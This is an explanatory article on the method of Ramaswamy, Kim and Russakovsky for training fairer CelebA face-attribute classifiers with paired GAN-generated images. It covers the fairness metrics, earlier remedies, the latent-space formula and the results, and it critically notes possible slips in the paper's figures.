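# Olga Russakovsky and colleagues on fairer face-attribute classifiers trained with balanced synthetic images

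## Biased attribute classifiers and the remedies tried before December 2020

Vikram Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and Olga Russakovsky of Princeton University posted *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* in December 2020 and published it at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in 2021. Their method trains fairer image classifiers by adding synthetic faces to the training data. A single image generator, trained on biased photographs, makes these faces in pairs. The faces in each pair share the attribute the classifier should recognise but differ in an attribute that should not matter.

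An attribute classifier predicts whether an image shows a given attribute, such as a hat, which is called the target attribute. A protected attribute is one that should not affect the prediction, typically perceived gender, age or race. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain the problem using glasses as the protected attribute, because glasses are easy to see and images that add or remove them are unlikely to reinforce a stereotype. People often wear hats and sunglasses together outdoors and take both off indoors. If most photographs of hats therefore also show glasses, a classifier can do well in training by relying on glasses. It may then miss a hat on someone without glasses, or report one on a bareheaded person with glasses. Ordinary training does little to discourage this because it minimises the average error, and too few people break the pattern to affect that average much.

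Experiments on this problem often use CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity face photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no attribute labels. Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). (The Princeton paper misprints the number of images as 2,022,599. Liu and colleagues report a little over eight million labels, which fits 40 for each of some 200,000 images.) The annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China, according to *Fairness GAN* by Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018). Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that one of the 40 labels, "Male", records perceived gender, since a labelling company assigned it. They point out that gender is not binary, but use the binary label.

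Their image generator is a GAN, or generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector, a list of random numbers (512 in the Princeton model), into an image. The set of all possible latent vectors is called the latent space. The discriminator learns to distinguish real photographs from generated images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for photographs. After training, each new latent vector yields a new face, so the supply is practically unlimited, but the faces resemble the training data. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019) sampled from a GAN trained on CelebA, and 67% of the faces counted as female. Similarly, if most people with hats in the training data also wear glasses, most generated faces with hats will have glasses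 too.

### How to measure accuracy and bias

Ramaswamy and colleagues measure accuracy with one metric, average precision (AP), and bias with three others. To compute AP, they rank the test images by the classifier's score, highest first. For each image that has the attribute, they calculate the share of images from the top of the ranking through that one that have it. AP is the average of those shares. If hats appear in the first, second and fourth of five images, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is 0.92 (papers often multiply by 100). Higher is better, and AP needs no decision threshold. But a classifier can have a high AP while most of its mistakes fall on one group.

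The difference in equality of opportunity (DEO) is the gap between two groups' false negative rates (FNR), the shares of real cases that the classifier misses. With $g$ for the protected attribute,

$$\mathrm{DEO} = \left|\,\mathrm{FNR}_{g=1} - \mathrm{FNR}_{g=-1}\,\right|$$

Difference in equality of opportunity (DEO) is the gap between two groups' false negative rates, so lower is better. A CelebA smiling classifier in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, by Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), missed 11.2% of smiles on faces labeled Male and 5.0% on other faces, a DEO of 6.2 percentage points. DEO leaves out false positives, which were more common for women in this case. The classifier wrongly classified 16.5% of unsmiling women and 11.9% of unsmiling men as smiling.

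Bias amplification (BA) is a measure of how far predictions exaggerate a correlation in the data. The definition comes from Angelina Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*. For one target attribute $T$, its prediction $\hat T$ and two groups $a$, it reduces to

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a} \sigma_a \left[\,P(\hat T = 1 \mid a) - P(T = 1 \mid a)\,\right]$$

where $\sigma_a$ is $+1$ if the attribute and the group occur together more often than chance would have it, and $-1$ otherwise. Their example is a set of 80 images: 30 women painting, 10 women not painting, 10 men painting and 30 men not painting. So 75% of the women paint and 25% of the men. Suppose a classifier reports painting for 85% of the women and 20% of the men. It has pushed the women's rate up by 0.10 and the men's down by 0.05, each time in the direction of the existing correlation, and BA is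 0.075. If it reported 70% and 30% instead, BA would be −0.05. A negative value is the reverse of amplification, and Ramaswamy and colleagues read a strongly negative one as bias in the opposite direction.

BA is a modest standard, since a perfect classifier has a BA of zero however lopsided the data are. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model can predict a label at different rates for men and women without amplifying bias, as long as those rates match the training data. An older formula, from Zhao and colleagues in 2017, went wrong when one group dominated a dataset. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, men make up about 71% of the people overall but only 56% of those in images with an oven. The older formula links ovens with men because men are the majority in those images, while the newer formula correctly links ovens with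 women.

DEO and BA both depend on the threshold, the score at which the classifier switches from no to yes. That dependence can be severe: Wang and Russakovsky recalibrated the threshold of one gender predictor and saw the older BA figure drop from 0.040 to 0.001, with no change to the model. The last measure, KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence), avoids thresholds by comparing the whole distribution of scores in one group with that in the other. The divergence of a distribution $p$ from a distribution $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is not symmetric, so the measure adds up both directions:

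$$\mathrm{KL}[s_{g=1,t}\,\|\,s_{g=-1,t}] + \mathrm{KL}[s_{g=-1,t}\,\|\,s_{g=1,t}]$$

Here $s_{g,t}$ is the distribution of scores for images with protected value $g$ and target value $t$. The sum is computed separately for positive images ($t=1$) and negative ones ($t=-1$), and it is zero when the distributions are identical. For example, if people in hats are scored either "low" or "high", and half of the men and three quarters of the women score high, the two terms are 0.144 and 0.131 and the sum is about 0.27.

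Skew describes the data and has nothing to do with the classifier. It is the share of a target attribute's positive images that belong to the more common protected group:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\max(N_{-1}, N_{1})}{N_{-1} + N_{1}}$$

with $N_g$ for the number of positive images in group $g$. It runs from 0.5 to 1. Painting has a skew of 0.75 in the example above. In CelebA's training images black hair has a skew of 0.52, close to even, and arched eyebrows have 0.92, nearly all of them on women.

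Small differences in the bias measures may not be reliable. Wang and Russakovsky trained each of three network designs five times on CelebA. The designs' ranking by AP was consistent, but the confidence intervals for BA overlapped too much to show which design was fairer.

### Remedies that change the training

In 2019 Russakovsky's group compared the main remedies in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Zeyu Wang, Klint Qinami and colleagues, published at CVPR 2020). They began with a bias they could control. They took the 50,000 small training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object, and made five of the classes 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale. A standard network trained on this mixture classified 89.0% of colour test images correctly, while a network trained only on greyscale images classified 93.0% correctly. The first network had learned to treat colour as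 a sign of the five mostly colour classes, which reduced its accuracy by more than the extra information in colour increased it.

The simplest remedy is to give rare combinations more weight in training (reweighting) or to show them more often (oversampling), which has much the same effect. But the network may memorise the few images it sees repeatedly. On the CIFAR test, oversampling raised mean accuracy only from 88.5% to 89.1%.

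Adversarial training trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's internal features, and trains the classifier to prevent accurate predictions. With this method, accuracy fell to about 84%. Wang and colleagues attributed the drop to the fact that other information can act as a proxy for a protected attribute. For example, a loan applicant who has worked as a nurse is probably a woman, so removing information about gender also means removing employment history, which the bank needs.

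Domain-independent training does the opposite and uses the protected attribute explicitly. The network learns a separate classifier for each protected group on top of shared features. At test time it adds up the classifiers' scores, so it needs no group label for a new image. This method reached 92.0%.

The group then moved to CelebA with gender as the protected attribute. They trained on 39 attributes and scored 34 of them by mean AP, weighting the positive test images so that men and women counted equally. If an attribute appeared on 30 women and 10 men, for instance, each man would have a weight of 2 and each woman a weight of two thirds.

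| Training method | Weighted mean AP (%) | BA (older formula) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no remedy | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Domain-independent | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

Adversarial training again did worse than no remedy. Oversampling, the crudest remedy in the comparison, did best on CelebA, although Wang and colleagues present domain-independent training as the best method overall, and it was the best on CIFAR. They attribute this to CelebA's large size and fairly low skew, which give the network enough different examples of the rare combinations to avoid overfitting. Domain-independent training worked best where skew was high. It improved on the baseline for 24 of the 34 attributes, including every attribute with a skew above 0.8. At lower skew, splitting the data between two classifiers could hurt more than it helped.

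In her August 2020 talk slides, *Fairness in visual recognition*, Russakovsky called adversarial de-biasing "not nearly as effective as claimed". She also announced a paper in preparation under the question "can we generate the data we need?"

### Generators built to produce fairer data

Sattigeri and colleagues had already tried generating fairer training data with Fairness GAN. Their generator takes a protected attribute and random noise and produces an image with a label. Besides the usual adversarial training for realism, the generator is penalised when another network can predict the protected attribute from the label alone. For CelebA, they used "attractive" as the label, to stand in for a human decision such as hiring, and then trained a new classifier on the generated data. A classifier trained on the real photographs missed 42% of the men whom annotators had called attractive and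 12% of the women. With data from the version of Fairness GAN that aims at equality of opportunity, the figures were 44% and 21%. The gap narrowed only because the miss rate rose much more for women than for men, and overall error rose from 20% to 27%.

Choi and colleagues tried to train a balanced generator without labels for the protected attribute. They used a large biased dataset and a small reference set whose make-up was closer to the desired one. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and its output determines how much each biased-set image counts when the GAN trains. If the sets are of equal size and the classifier puts the odds at four to one that an image came from the reference set, that image counts four times. This gives underrepresented faces more influence without anyone having to specify the group. On CelebA, the method cut the imbalance in the generated faces by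 up to 34.6% on average compared with simpler approaches. It depends on having a good reference set.

Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, came closest to the Princeton idea. They used StarGAN, a GAN that redraws an existing photograph with a chosen attribute changed. From each CelebA face they made three more, one with the gender flipped, one with the age flipped and one with both, and gave them all the original's smiling label. Adding these to the training data cut the average difference in true positive rates between the four age-and-gender groups from 6.7 to 3.5 points, and the difference in false positive rates from 6.4 to 2.8. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.9%. On this task, a reweighting method in the same comparison did about as well without the synthetic faces, with differences of 2.7 and 3.1 points and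 an accuracy of 89.3%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues object that all three methods need a new GAN for each bias one wants to correct. This is a real burden with Fairness GAN, because the label is part of what its generator learns. The objection applies less to the method of Sharmanska and colleagues, whose GAN is trained without the target attribute. That GAN could be reused for different targets, such as hats and smiles, as long as the protected attributes stay the same.

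The technique for using only one GAN came from Denton and colleagues, who were instead testing whether a smiling classifier would change its answer if something irrelevant about a face changed. They trained a GAN on CelebA, along with an encoder that estimates the latent vector behind a photograph. For each attribute, they collected 800 latent vectors of faces that had it and 800 of faces that did not, and fitted a hyperplane, a flat boundary, between the two sets. The attribute's direction, $\mathbf{d}$, is perpendicular to that boundary. Adding a multiple of $\mathbf{d}$ to a latent vector $\mathbf{z}$ gives the face more of the attribute, and subtracting it gives less. If $G$ is the generator and $f$ is the smiling classifier's score, the average of $f(G(\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{d})) - f(G(\mathbf{z}))$ over many faces measures how much the attribute affects the score. Moving faces along directions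 such as youth or heavy makeup flipped some of the predictions, although the mouths stayed nearly the same.

Denton and colleagues used these faces to test a finished classifier, not to train one. The faces were also not clean enough for training. Attributes that go together in CelebA stayed partly entangled in the latent space, so moving along the makeup direction sometimes also changed hair length or removed a beard. They did not manipulate the Male label because they thought such images would present a narrow set of celebrity looks as what men and women are like, and they advised other researchers to avoid altering images by gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only glasses in their illustrations, but gender was the main protected attribute in their experiments.

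## The December 2020 method: paired synthetic faces from one generator

Denton and colleagues had moved faces along an attribute's direction in latent space, but other attributes often changed too. If hats and glasses go together in the training photographs, adding glasses in this way tends to add a hat as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues corrected the direction so that the hat should stay as it was, and set the distance separately for each face. They call the method paired augmentation. With hats as the target attribute and glasses as the protected one, it works as follows:

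1. Train a GAN on the biased photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a Progressive GAN, a design that learns to make small images before larger ones, trained on CelebA's training images.
2. Generate 10,000 faces and label them with ordinary attribute classifiers trained on the real photographs. The hat classifier in this step is the baseline itself.
3. Fit a hyperplane in the latent space for each attribute, one between hats and no hats and another between glasses and no glasses. The fitting method is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between two sets of points.
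4. Draw 160,000 new latent vectors. For each vector $\mathbf{z}$, compute a partner $\mathbf{z}'$ with the same hat score and the opposite glasses score.
5. Turn both vectors into images, and give both the hat label that the baseline predicts for the first.
6. Train a new hat classifier on the real photographs plus the 160,000 pairs.

In the released code, *linear.py* computes the partners. It fits the hyperplanes on the first 10,000 latent vectors, sets aside the next 5,000 for validation and moves the following 160,000, so no face used to fit the hyperplanes appears in the training pairs. The 160,000 starting vectors are the same for every target attribute, but their partners differ because each partner must preserve the target attribute, and the change that preserves a hat generally doesn't also preserve a smile.

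The method needs protected-attribute labels on the real photographs only to learn the glasses boundary and to measure bias afterwards. The final hat classifier never receives a glasses label, whereas domain-independent training requires a group label for each training image.

Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that a flat boundary separates faces with an attribute from faces without it reasonably well, as Denton and colleagues had found. In principle, any classifier that takes latent vectors as input could define the pairs, but a flat boundary gives an exact formula for the partner.

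### The shortest move that keeps the hat

Let $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{w}_g$ be vectors of length 1, perpendicular to the hat hyperplane and the glasses hyperplane. The two scores of a latent vector are

$$h_t(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_t, \qquad h_g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_g$$

where the intercepts $b_t$ and $b_g$ fix where each boundary lies. Each score is a signed distance. A positive hat score means that the vector is on the hat side, and a large one means that it is far from the boundary. The partner has to satisfy two conditions:

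$$h_t(\mathbf{z}') = h_t(\mathbf{z}), \qquad h_g(\mathbf{z}') = -h_g(\mathbf{z})$$

Two equations in 512 unknowns have infinitely many solutions. Ramaswamy and colleagues choose the one closest to $\mathbf{z}$ to change the latent vector as little as possible.

To find it, write the move as $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z}$, and let $c = \mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{w}_t$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The conditions become

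$$\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = 0, \qquad \mathbf{w}_g\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta} = -2h_g(\mathbf{z})$$

Any part of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ perpendicular to both $\mathbf{w}_t$ and $\mathbf{w}_g$ would lengthen the move without affecting either condition. The shortest move therefore has the form $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \alpha\mathbf{w}_g + \beta\mathbf{w}_t$. The first condition gives $\alpha c + \beta = 0$, so $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \alpha(\mathbf{w}_g - c\,\mathbf{w}_t)$. The second then gives $\alpha(1-c^2) = -2h_g(\mathbf{z})$. Substituting for $\alpha$ and $c$ produces the formula in the paper:

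$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - 2\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{z} + b_g}{1-(\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{w}_t)^2}\right)\left(\mathbf{w}_g - (\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{w}_t)\,\mathbf{w}_t\right)$$

The last bracket is the glasses direction with its hat component removed. In slides from January 2021, Russakovsky says the inspiration was a 2018 paper by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, who had used a similar projection in adversarial training.

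A two-dimensional example with zero intercepts shows what the correction does. Let $\mathbf{w}_t = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$, so that $c = 0.6$ and the hat and glasses directions partly overlap. The face $\mathbf{z} = (1, 0.5)$ has a hat score of 1 and a glasses score of $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, so it has both. The glasses direction without its hat component is $(0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$, and the formula gives

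$$\mathbf{z}' = (1, 0.5) - \frac{2}{0.64}\,(0, 0.8) = (1, -2)$$

The hat score is still 1, and the glasses score is now $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$.

Reflecting the face in the glasses hyperplane instead, by moving straight along $\mathbf{w}_g$, would remove the hat as well as the glasses. The reflected point is $(1, 0.5) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (-0.2, -1.1)$. Its glasses score is again −1, but its hat score has dropped to −0.2. If this image were still labelled as a hat, the classifier would be trained on a wrong label.

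Keeping the hat requires a longer move. The vector $\mathbf{w}_g - c\,\mathbf{w}_t$ has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so the length of the whole move is

$$\|\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}\| = \frac{2\,|h_g(\mathbf{z})|}{\sqrt{1-(\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{w}_t)^2}}$$

The move has length 2.5 in the example, against 2 for the reflection. With a cosine of 0.9 its length would be 4.6, and with 0.99 it would be 14.2. If the two directions coincided, no move could change one score without changing the other. Long moves are risky because the GAN learned to make faces from latent vectors in a particular region and may make worse ones outside it. The attributes most closely linked in the latent space are therefore the hardest to separate this way.

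The formula also holds only the target attribute fixed, so other attributes can change, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. For example, removing someone's glasses may make them look younger or change their hair.

The same idea extends to two protected attributes, such as gender and age. Each face then needs three partners: one with the gender score flipped, one with the age score flipped and one with both flipped. Ramaswamy and colleagues find these partners by gradient descent, a numerical search in small steps.

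### Why pairs balance the data

Suppose the GAN makes 100 faces in which hats and glasses usually go together. Each face gets a partner with the same hat status and the opposite glasses status:

| | Original faces | Partners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, glasses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Hat, no glasses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No hat, glasses | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No hat, no glasses | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Among the original faces, 80% of people with glasses wear a hat, compared with 20% of people without glasses. With the partners included, 50% of each group wear a hat, so glasses no longer help to predict a hat.

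The totals are equal here because half of the original faces had hats. Pairing balances glasses among faces with hats and among faces without them, but it does not make hats more common. If the four groups had started at 8, 2, 18 and 72, they would end at 10, 10, 90 and 90. One in ten people would then wear a hat, both among those with glasses and among those without. Ramaswamy and colleagues aim for this property; they want the probability of the target attribute to be the same whatever the protected attribute is.

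The argument applies only to the synthetic images, but the classifier also trains on the real photographs, which are as biased as before. CelebA has 162,770 training images, and the pairs add 320,000. If the real photographs followed the same 40-10-10-40 pattern, the share of hats that come with glasses would fall from 80% to about 60% in the combined data. A classifier would still benefit from relying on glasses, but much less.

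The counting also assumes that every partner keeps its hat status but changes its glasses status. Suppose 8 of the 40 people who should lose only their glasses also lose their hats. The training set would still list 50 people with hats and no glasses, but 8 of them would be bareheaded. These errors would fall in the group that the method is supposed to supply with good examples. A biased boundary can cause such errors.

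### Which label to give the pair

No person labels the synthetic faces, so a model has to. The baseline is an awkward choice because the method is meant to correct its bias. If it tends to miss hats on people without glasses, it will also label many synthetic faces with hats but no glasses as "no hat".

Ramaswamy and colleagues reduce this problem by using the baseline classifier to label only one face in each pair. The original face comes straight from the GAN, so it more often shows a common combination, such as a hat with glasses, on which the baseline is probably more accurate. The partner, which more often shows a rare combination, gets the same label as the original.

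The rule does not remove every error. Some original faces show the rare combination, and if the baseline misses the hat on one of these, the partner gets the same wrong label. But each pair has one face with glasses and one without, so the labels stay balanced between the two groups even when some are wrong.

### Network and training settings

The attribute classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image recognition network. It starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced its last layer with two new ones, with 2,048 units between them, and trained a separate classifier for each target attribute. The images are 64 by 64 pixels.

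The baseline and augmented classifiers both train for 20 passes through their data in batches of 32, with binary cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001. The augmented training set is about three times as large, so its classifier gets about three times as many updates. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 160,000 pairs because AP levelled off there when they tested different numbers on four attributes.

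From each training run they keep the version with the lowest loss on a validation set of images held back from training. This set has the same distribution as the real training images, and therefore the same correlations. Choosing by validation loss could therefore favour a version that still relies somewhat on the protected attribute, though they choose the baseline the same way.

Ramaswamy and colleagues computed DEO and BA using the threshold at which the classifier makes as many positive predictions on the validation set as there are actual positives. They report that other thresholds changed the values but not the findings.

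### Tests of the design

Ramaswamy and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. They compared the results on the validation set, with gender as the protected attribute, and averaged them over 20 target attributes. They call six of these attributes gender-dependent because the annotators seem to have applied the labels differently to men and women. For example, the men labeled "young" look much older than the women labeled "young". The researchers call the other 14 attributes, including hats and smiling, gender-independent.

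The most informative test leaves out the partners. The classifier trains on the real photographs and the original synthetic faces, without $G(\mathbf{z}')$.

| Training data | AP | DEO | BA | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images and original synthetic faces | 82.9 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Real images and full pairs | 82.6 | 16.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

(The KL of 1.3 may be a slip. The paper's separate figures for the two kinds of attribute average to about 1.0, while the same calculation for the other three measures reproduces the values in the table.)

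Without the partners, AP is slightly higher but all three bias measures are worse. They are also worse than the baseline's, so adding ordinary GAN images increased bias. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images and their labels are noisy, and that the GAN's faces may be more skewed than its training photographs. The 3.6-point difference in DEO is not large compared with the paper's 95% intervals on validation data, which extend about four points either way. Still, all three measures agree, so the method is unlikely to work merely by supplying more images.

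A second test compares four ways of moving the latent vector. The paper shows them in a drawing without formulas, but *linear.py* computes four moves that appear to be the same. Two are the full move and the plain reflection from the example above. The other two go half as far and stop on the glasses hyperplane, where the score is zero and indicates neither the presence nor the absence of glasses. The classifiers in this test were trained only on synthetic images. The table lists their AP alongside the hat and glasses scores each move would give the example face, which started at 1 for both.

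| Move | Hat score in the example | Glasses score in the example | AP, gender-dependent | AP, gender-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full move (the method) | 1 | −1 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
| Half of the full move | 1 | 0 | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| Plain reflection | −0.2 | −1 | 69.6 | 77.3 |
| Half of the reflection | 0.4 | 0 | 74.0 | 79.9 |

The plain reflection does clearly worst, as one would expect if it often removes the target attribute but leaves the label unchanged. Moving only half as far lowers the target score less (to 0.4 in the example, still on the hat side), and AP is 2.6 to 4.4 points higher. The full move keeps the target score, puts faces clearly on the other side of the protected boundary, and has the highest AP for both kinds of attribute. This supports the correction in the formula, but only as a way to get accurate training data, because the comparison does not include the bias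 measures.

The synthetic faces are also a fairly good training set by themselves. Adding the real photographs to the full pairs raises AP by only two or three points, to 78.1 on gender-dependent attributes and 84.5 on gender-independent ones.

The remaining tests deal with wrong labels. In one, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the hyperplanes to samples with different proportions of positive and negative faces. The hyperplanes became more accurate, but the classifiers trained on the resulting pairs performed about the same.

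Next they removed the faces for which the baseline's prediction differed between the original and the partner. If the baseline detects a hat in the original but not in the partner, the move may have removed the hat. Filtering made DEO worse, at 17.4 compared with 16.1 for the unfiltered method, possibly because it also removes good pairs. When the hat is still there and the baseline misses it because the glasses are gone, the pair shows the mistake that the new classifier should learn to avoid.

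They also tried taking the label from the hat hyperplane instead of the baseline. Both faces in a pair have the same hat score, so they still share a label, but the hyperplane only linearly approximates the baseline's output. DEO was 18.1 with these labels.

AP fell from 82.6 with the original method to 82.1 with filtering and 79.8 with labels from the hyperplane. The original method, which keeps every pair and uses the baseline's label, did best on both measures.

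## Results on CelebA in the CVPR 2021 paper

For their main results, Ramaswamy and colleagues moved from CelebA's validation images to its test images. They compared paired augmentation with the baseline on 26 target attributes, with gender as the protected attribute. Of the 39 labels other than "Male", they kept those that apply to 1% to 99% of the men and 1% to 99% of the women. This rule excluded the attributes most strongly linked to gender, such as moustaches and lipstick. They also dropped blurriness, because few images are labelled blurry, and necklaces, because the GAN's cropped faces don't include the neck.

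### Three kinds of attribute

Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through examples of each of the 26 attributes and sorted the attributes into three kinds. They call six inconsistently labelled: straight hair, wavy hair, big lips, big nose, oval face and pale skin. For these they often disagreed with the labels and could not tell positive examples from negative ones. Some noses were clearly big or clearly not, but most were in between, and the researchers suspect that different annotators labelled those differently.

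Another six attributes are gender-dependent, apparently labelled by different standards for men and women: young, attractive, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, pointy nose and receding hairline. In the paper's example, three men labelled young look older than three women labelled not young. A classifier can't reproduce such labels accurately without using gender, so some of its reliance on gender comes from the labels.

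The remaining 14 attributes are gender-independent: hats, glasses, earrings, bangs, smiling, open mouth, high cheekbones, narrow eyes, bags under the eyes, chubbiness and four hair colours. "Gender-independent" means that the annotators' standard does not depend on gender, though the attributes can still be more common in one gender, as earrings are among women.

A later audit partly supports this sorting. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images. On average, the two disagreed on 31% of images for the inconsistently labelled attributes, 30% for the gender-dependent ones and 17% for the gender-independent ones. The gender-independent attributes are more reliable overall, but they include high cheekbones, where the two people disagreed on 512 images, no better than chance, and narrow eyes,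 where they disagreed on 394.

CelebA's own labels for high cheekbones look better than that. Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, and only 343 had conflicting cheekbone labels. But even attributes that people can label consistently have some wrong labels. For both grey hair and earrings, 17% of the positive labels they checked were wrong, judging by the cropped faces. Such errors affect evaluation as well as training, because the test images have the same kind of labels.

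### Comparison with the baseline

The table gives the averages for each kind of attribute, with 95% confidence intervals. "Paired" stands for paired augmentation.

| Attributes | Classifier | AP | DEO | BA | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistently labelled (6) | Baseline | 66.3 ± 1.8 | 21.5 ± 4.4 | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| | Paired | 65.2 ± 1.9 | 16.5 ± 4.2 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 1.3 ± 0.4 |
| Gender-dependent (6) | Baseline | 78.6 ± 1.4 | 25.7 ± 3.5 | 2.3 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 0.2 |
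| | Paired | 77.8 ± 1.4 | 23.4 ± 3.6 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.2 |
| Gender-independent (14) | Baseline | 83.9 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 5.0 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 1.1 ± 0.5 |
| | Paired | 83.0 ± 1.6 | 13.9 ± 5.2 | 0.0 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.6 |

Every bias average improves modestly, and AP falls by about one point in each attribute group. On gender-independent attributes, the miss rates for men and women still differ by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 16.7 for the baseline. DEO improves most on the inconsistently labelled attributes, whose correct labels are hardest to determine. Ramaswamy and colleagues report results for these attributes only for completeness and warn that the classifiers may behave erratically.

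Results for individual attributes vary widely around the averages. DEO improves by 11.0 points for big noses, one of the inconsistently labelled attributes, but gets 3.3 points worse for arched eyebrows.

The intervals for the two classifiers overlap in 11 of the table's 12 comparisons, all except BA on the inconsistently labelled attributes. Overlap does not rule out an improvement. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common statistical mistakes, gives an example in which two 95% intervals overlap but the difference between the estimates is significant (P = 0.03).

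Here there is a further reason for caution, which is that both classifiers face the same test images. If the test set happens to contain many men whose hats are hard to see, both classifiers will miss more of them, and the difference between the classifiers will vary less than either result does. *Cold Case* (2019) makes this argument for classifiers of handwritten digits. For the gender-independent attributes, the uncertainty of the difference in DEO is roughly

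$$\sqrt{5.0^2 + 5.2^2 - 2\rho\,(5.0)(5.2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two classifiers' sampling errors. With no correlation it is 7.2 points, far more than the improvement of 2.8. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 2.3 points, and the improvement would be significant. The break-even point is about 0.85. A paired test would settle the matter, but Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report one.

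DEO improved for 21 of the 26 attributes. If each attribute had an even and independent chance of improving, 21 or more would improve about once in 800 tries. The attributes are not independent, because they share the same test faces and the same GAN, but a general improvement in DEO is still more likely than luck. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is at least as strong, because AP fell for all 26.

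Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how much a classifier's score changes between a synthetic face and its partner, a test Denton and colleagues had used on their smiling classifier. The average change fell from 0.12 to 0.09 on inconsistently labelled attributes, from 0.11 to 0.07 on gender-dependent ones and from 0.09 to 0.06 on gender-independent ones. This is weaker evidence than the results on real photographs, because the new classifier had trained on pairs made in the same way, with the same label for both faces.

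The test is more informative about the baseline. Men with arched eyebrows make up only 2.3% of the training images, and when the partner was supposed to be such a man, the baseline's score changed by 0.41. The score changed by only 0.09 when the partner was supposed to be a woman without arched eyebrows, a combination that makes up 33.7% of the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the baseline may make more mistakes on rare combinations, or that the rare attribute may be harder to preserve when the face changes. If the attribute is harder to preserve, some of the men in the training pairs would be labeled as having arched eyebrows when they don't, which could be one reason why DEO got worse for this attribute.

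### Skew

The method's clearest weakness is its performance on highly skewed attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared it with domain-independent training on the 20 gender-dependent and gender-independent attributes, which they split at a skew of 0.7.

| Measure | Paired, low or moderate skew | Domain-independent, low or moderate skew | Paired, high skew | Domain-independent, high skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
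| AP | 81.4 ± 1.5 | 83.4 ± 1.3 | 80.4 ± 1.5 | 80.7 ± 1.6 |
| DEO | 6.0 ± 3.0 | 7.0 ± 3.1 | 23.9 ± 5.5 | 14.9 ± 5.6 |
| BA | −0.1 ± 0.5 | −0.1 ± 0.5 | 0.9 ± 0.4 | −0.4 ± 0.5 |
| KL | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.7 | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 0.8 ± 1.0 |

They conclude that paired augmentation is better at low to moderate skew and domain-independent training is better at high skew. The evidence is stronger for high skew, where paired augmentation trails by nine points of DEO, a difference that would be significant even if the two methods had been tested on different images. At low to moderate skew, paired augmentation leads by one point of DEO, which is well within the uncertainty, and by 0.5 in KL, but its AP is two points lower.

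High skew is also the more common case. The paper's overall averages for paired augmentation (DEO 16.7, BA 0.5 and KL 1.0) fit the figures in the table only if about 12 of the 20 attributes have high skew. Weighting the domain-independent results in the same way gives an average DEO of about 11.7, five points better than paired augmentation. (The AP figures don't fit together. Averages of 81.4 and 80.4 on the two parts can't produce the overall 81.5 that the paper reports, so one of them is probably a slip.)

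Attributes differ in more than their skew, so Ramaswamy and colleagues also varied the skew of a single attribute, high cheekbones, testing values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They conclude from their analysis of skew that the augmentation is most effective when skew is low to moderate. High cheekbones was a slightly unlucky choice, because the two annotators in the later audit disagreed badly about it.

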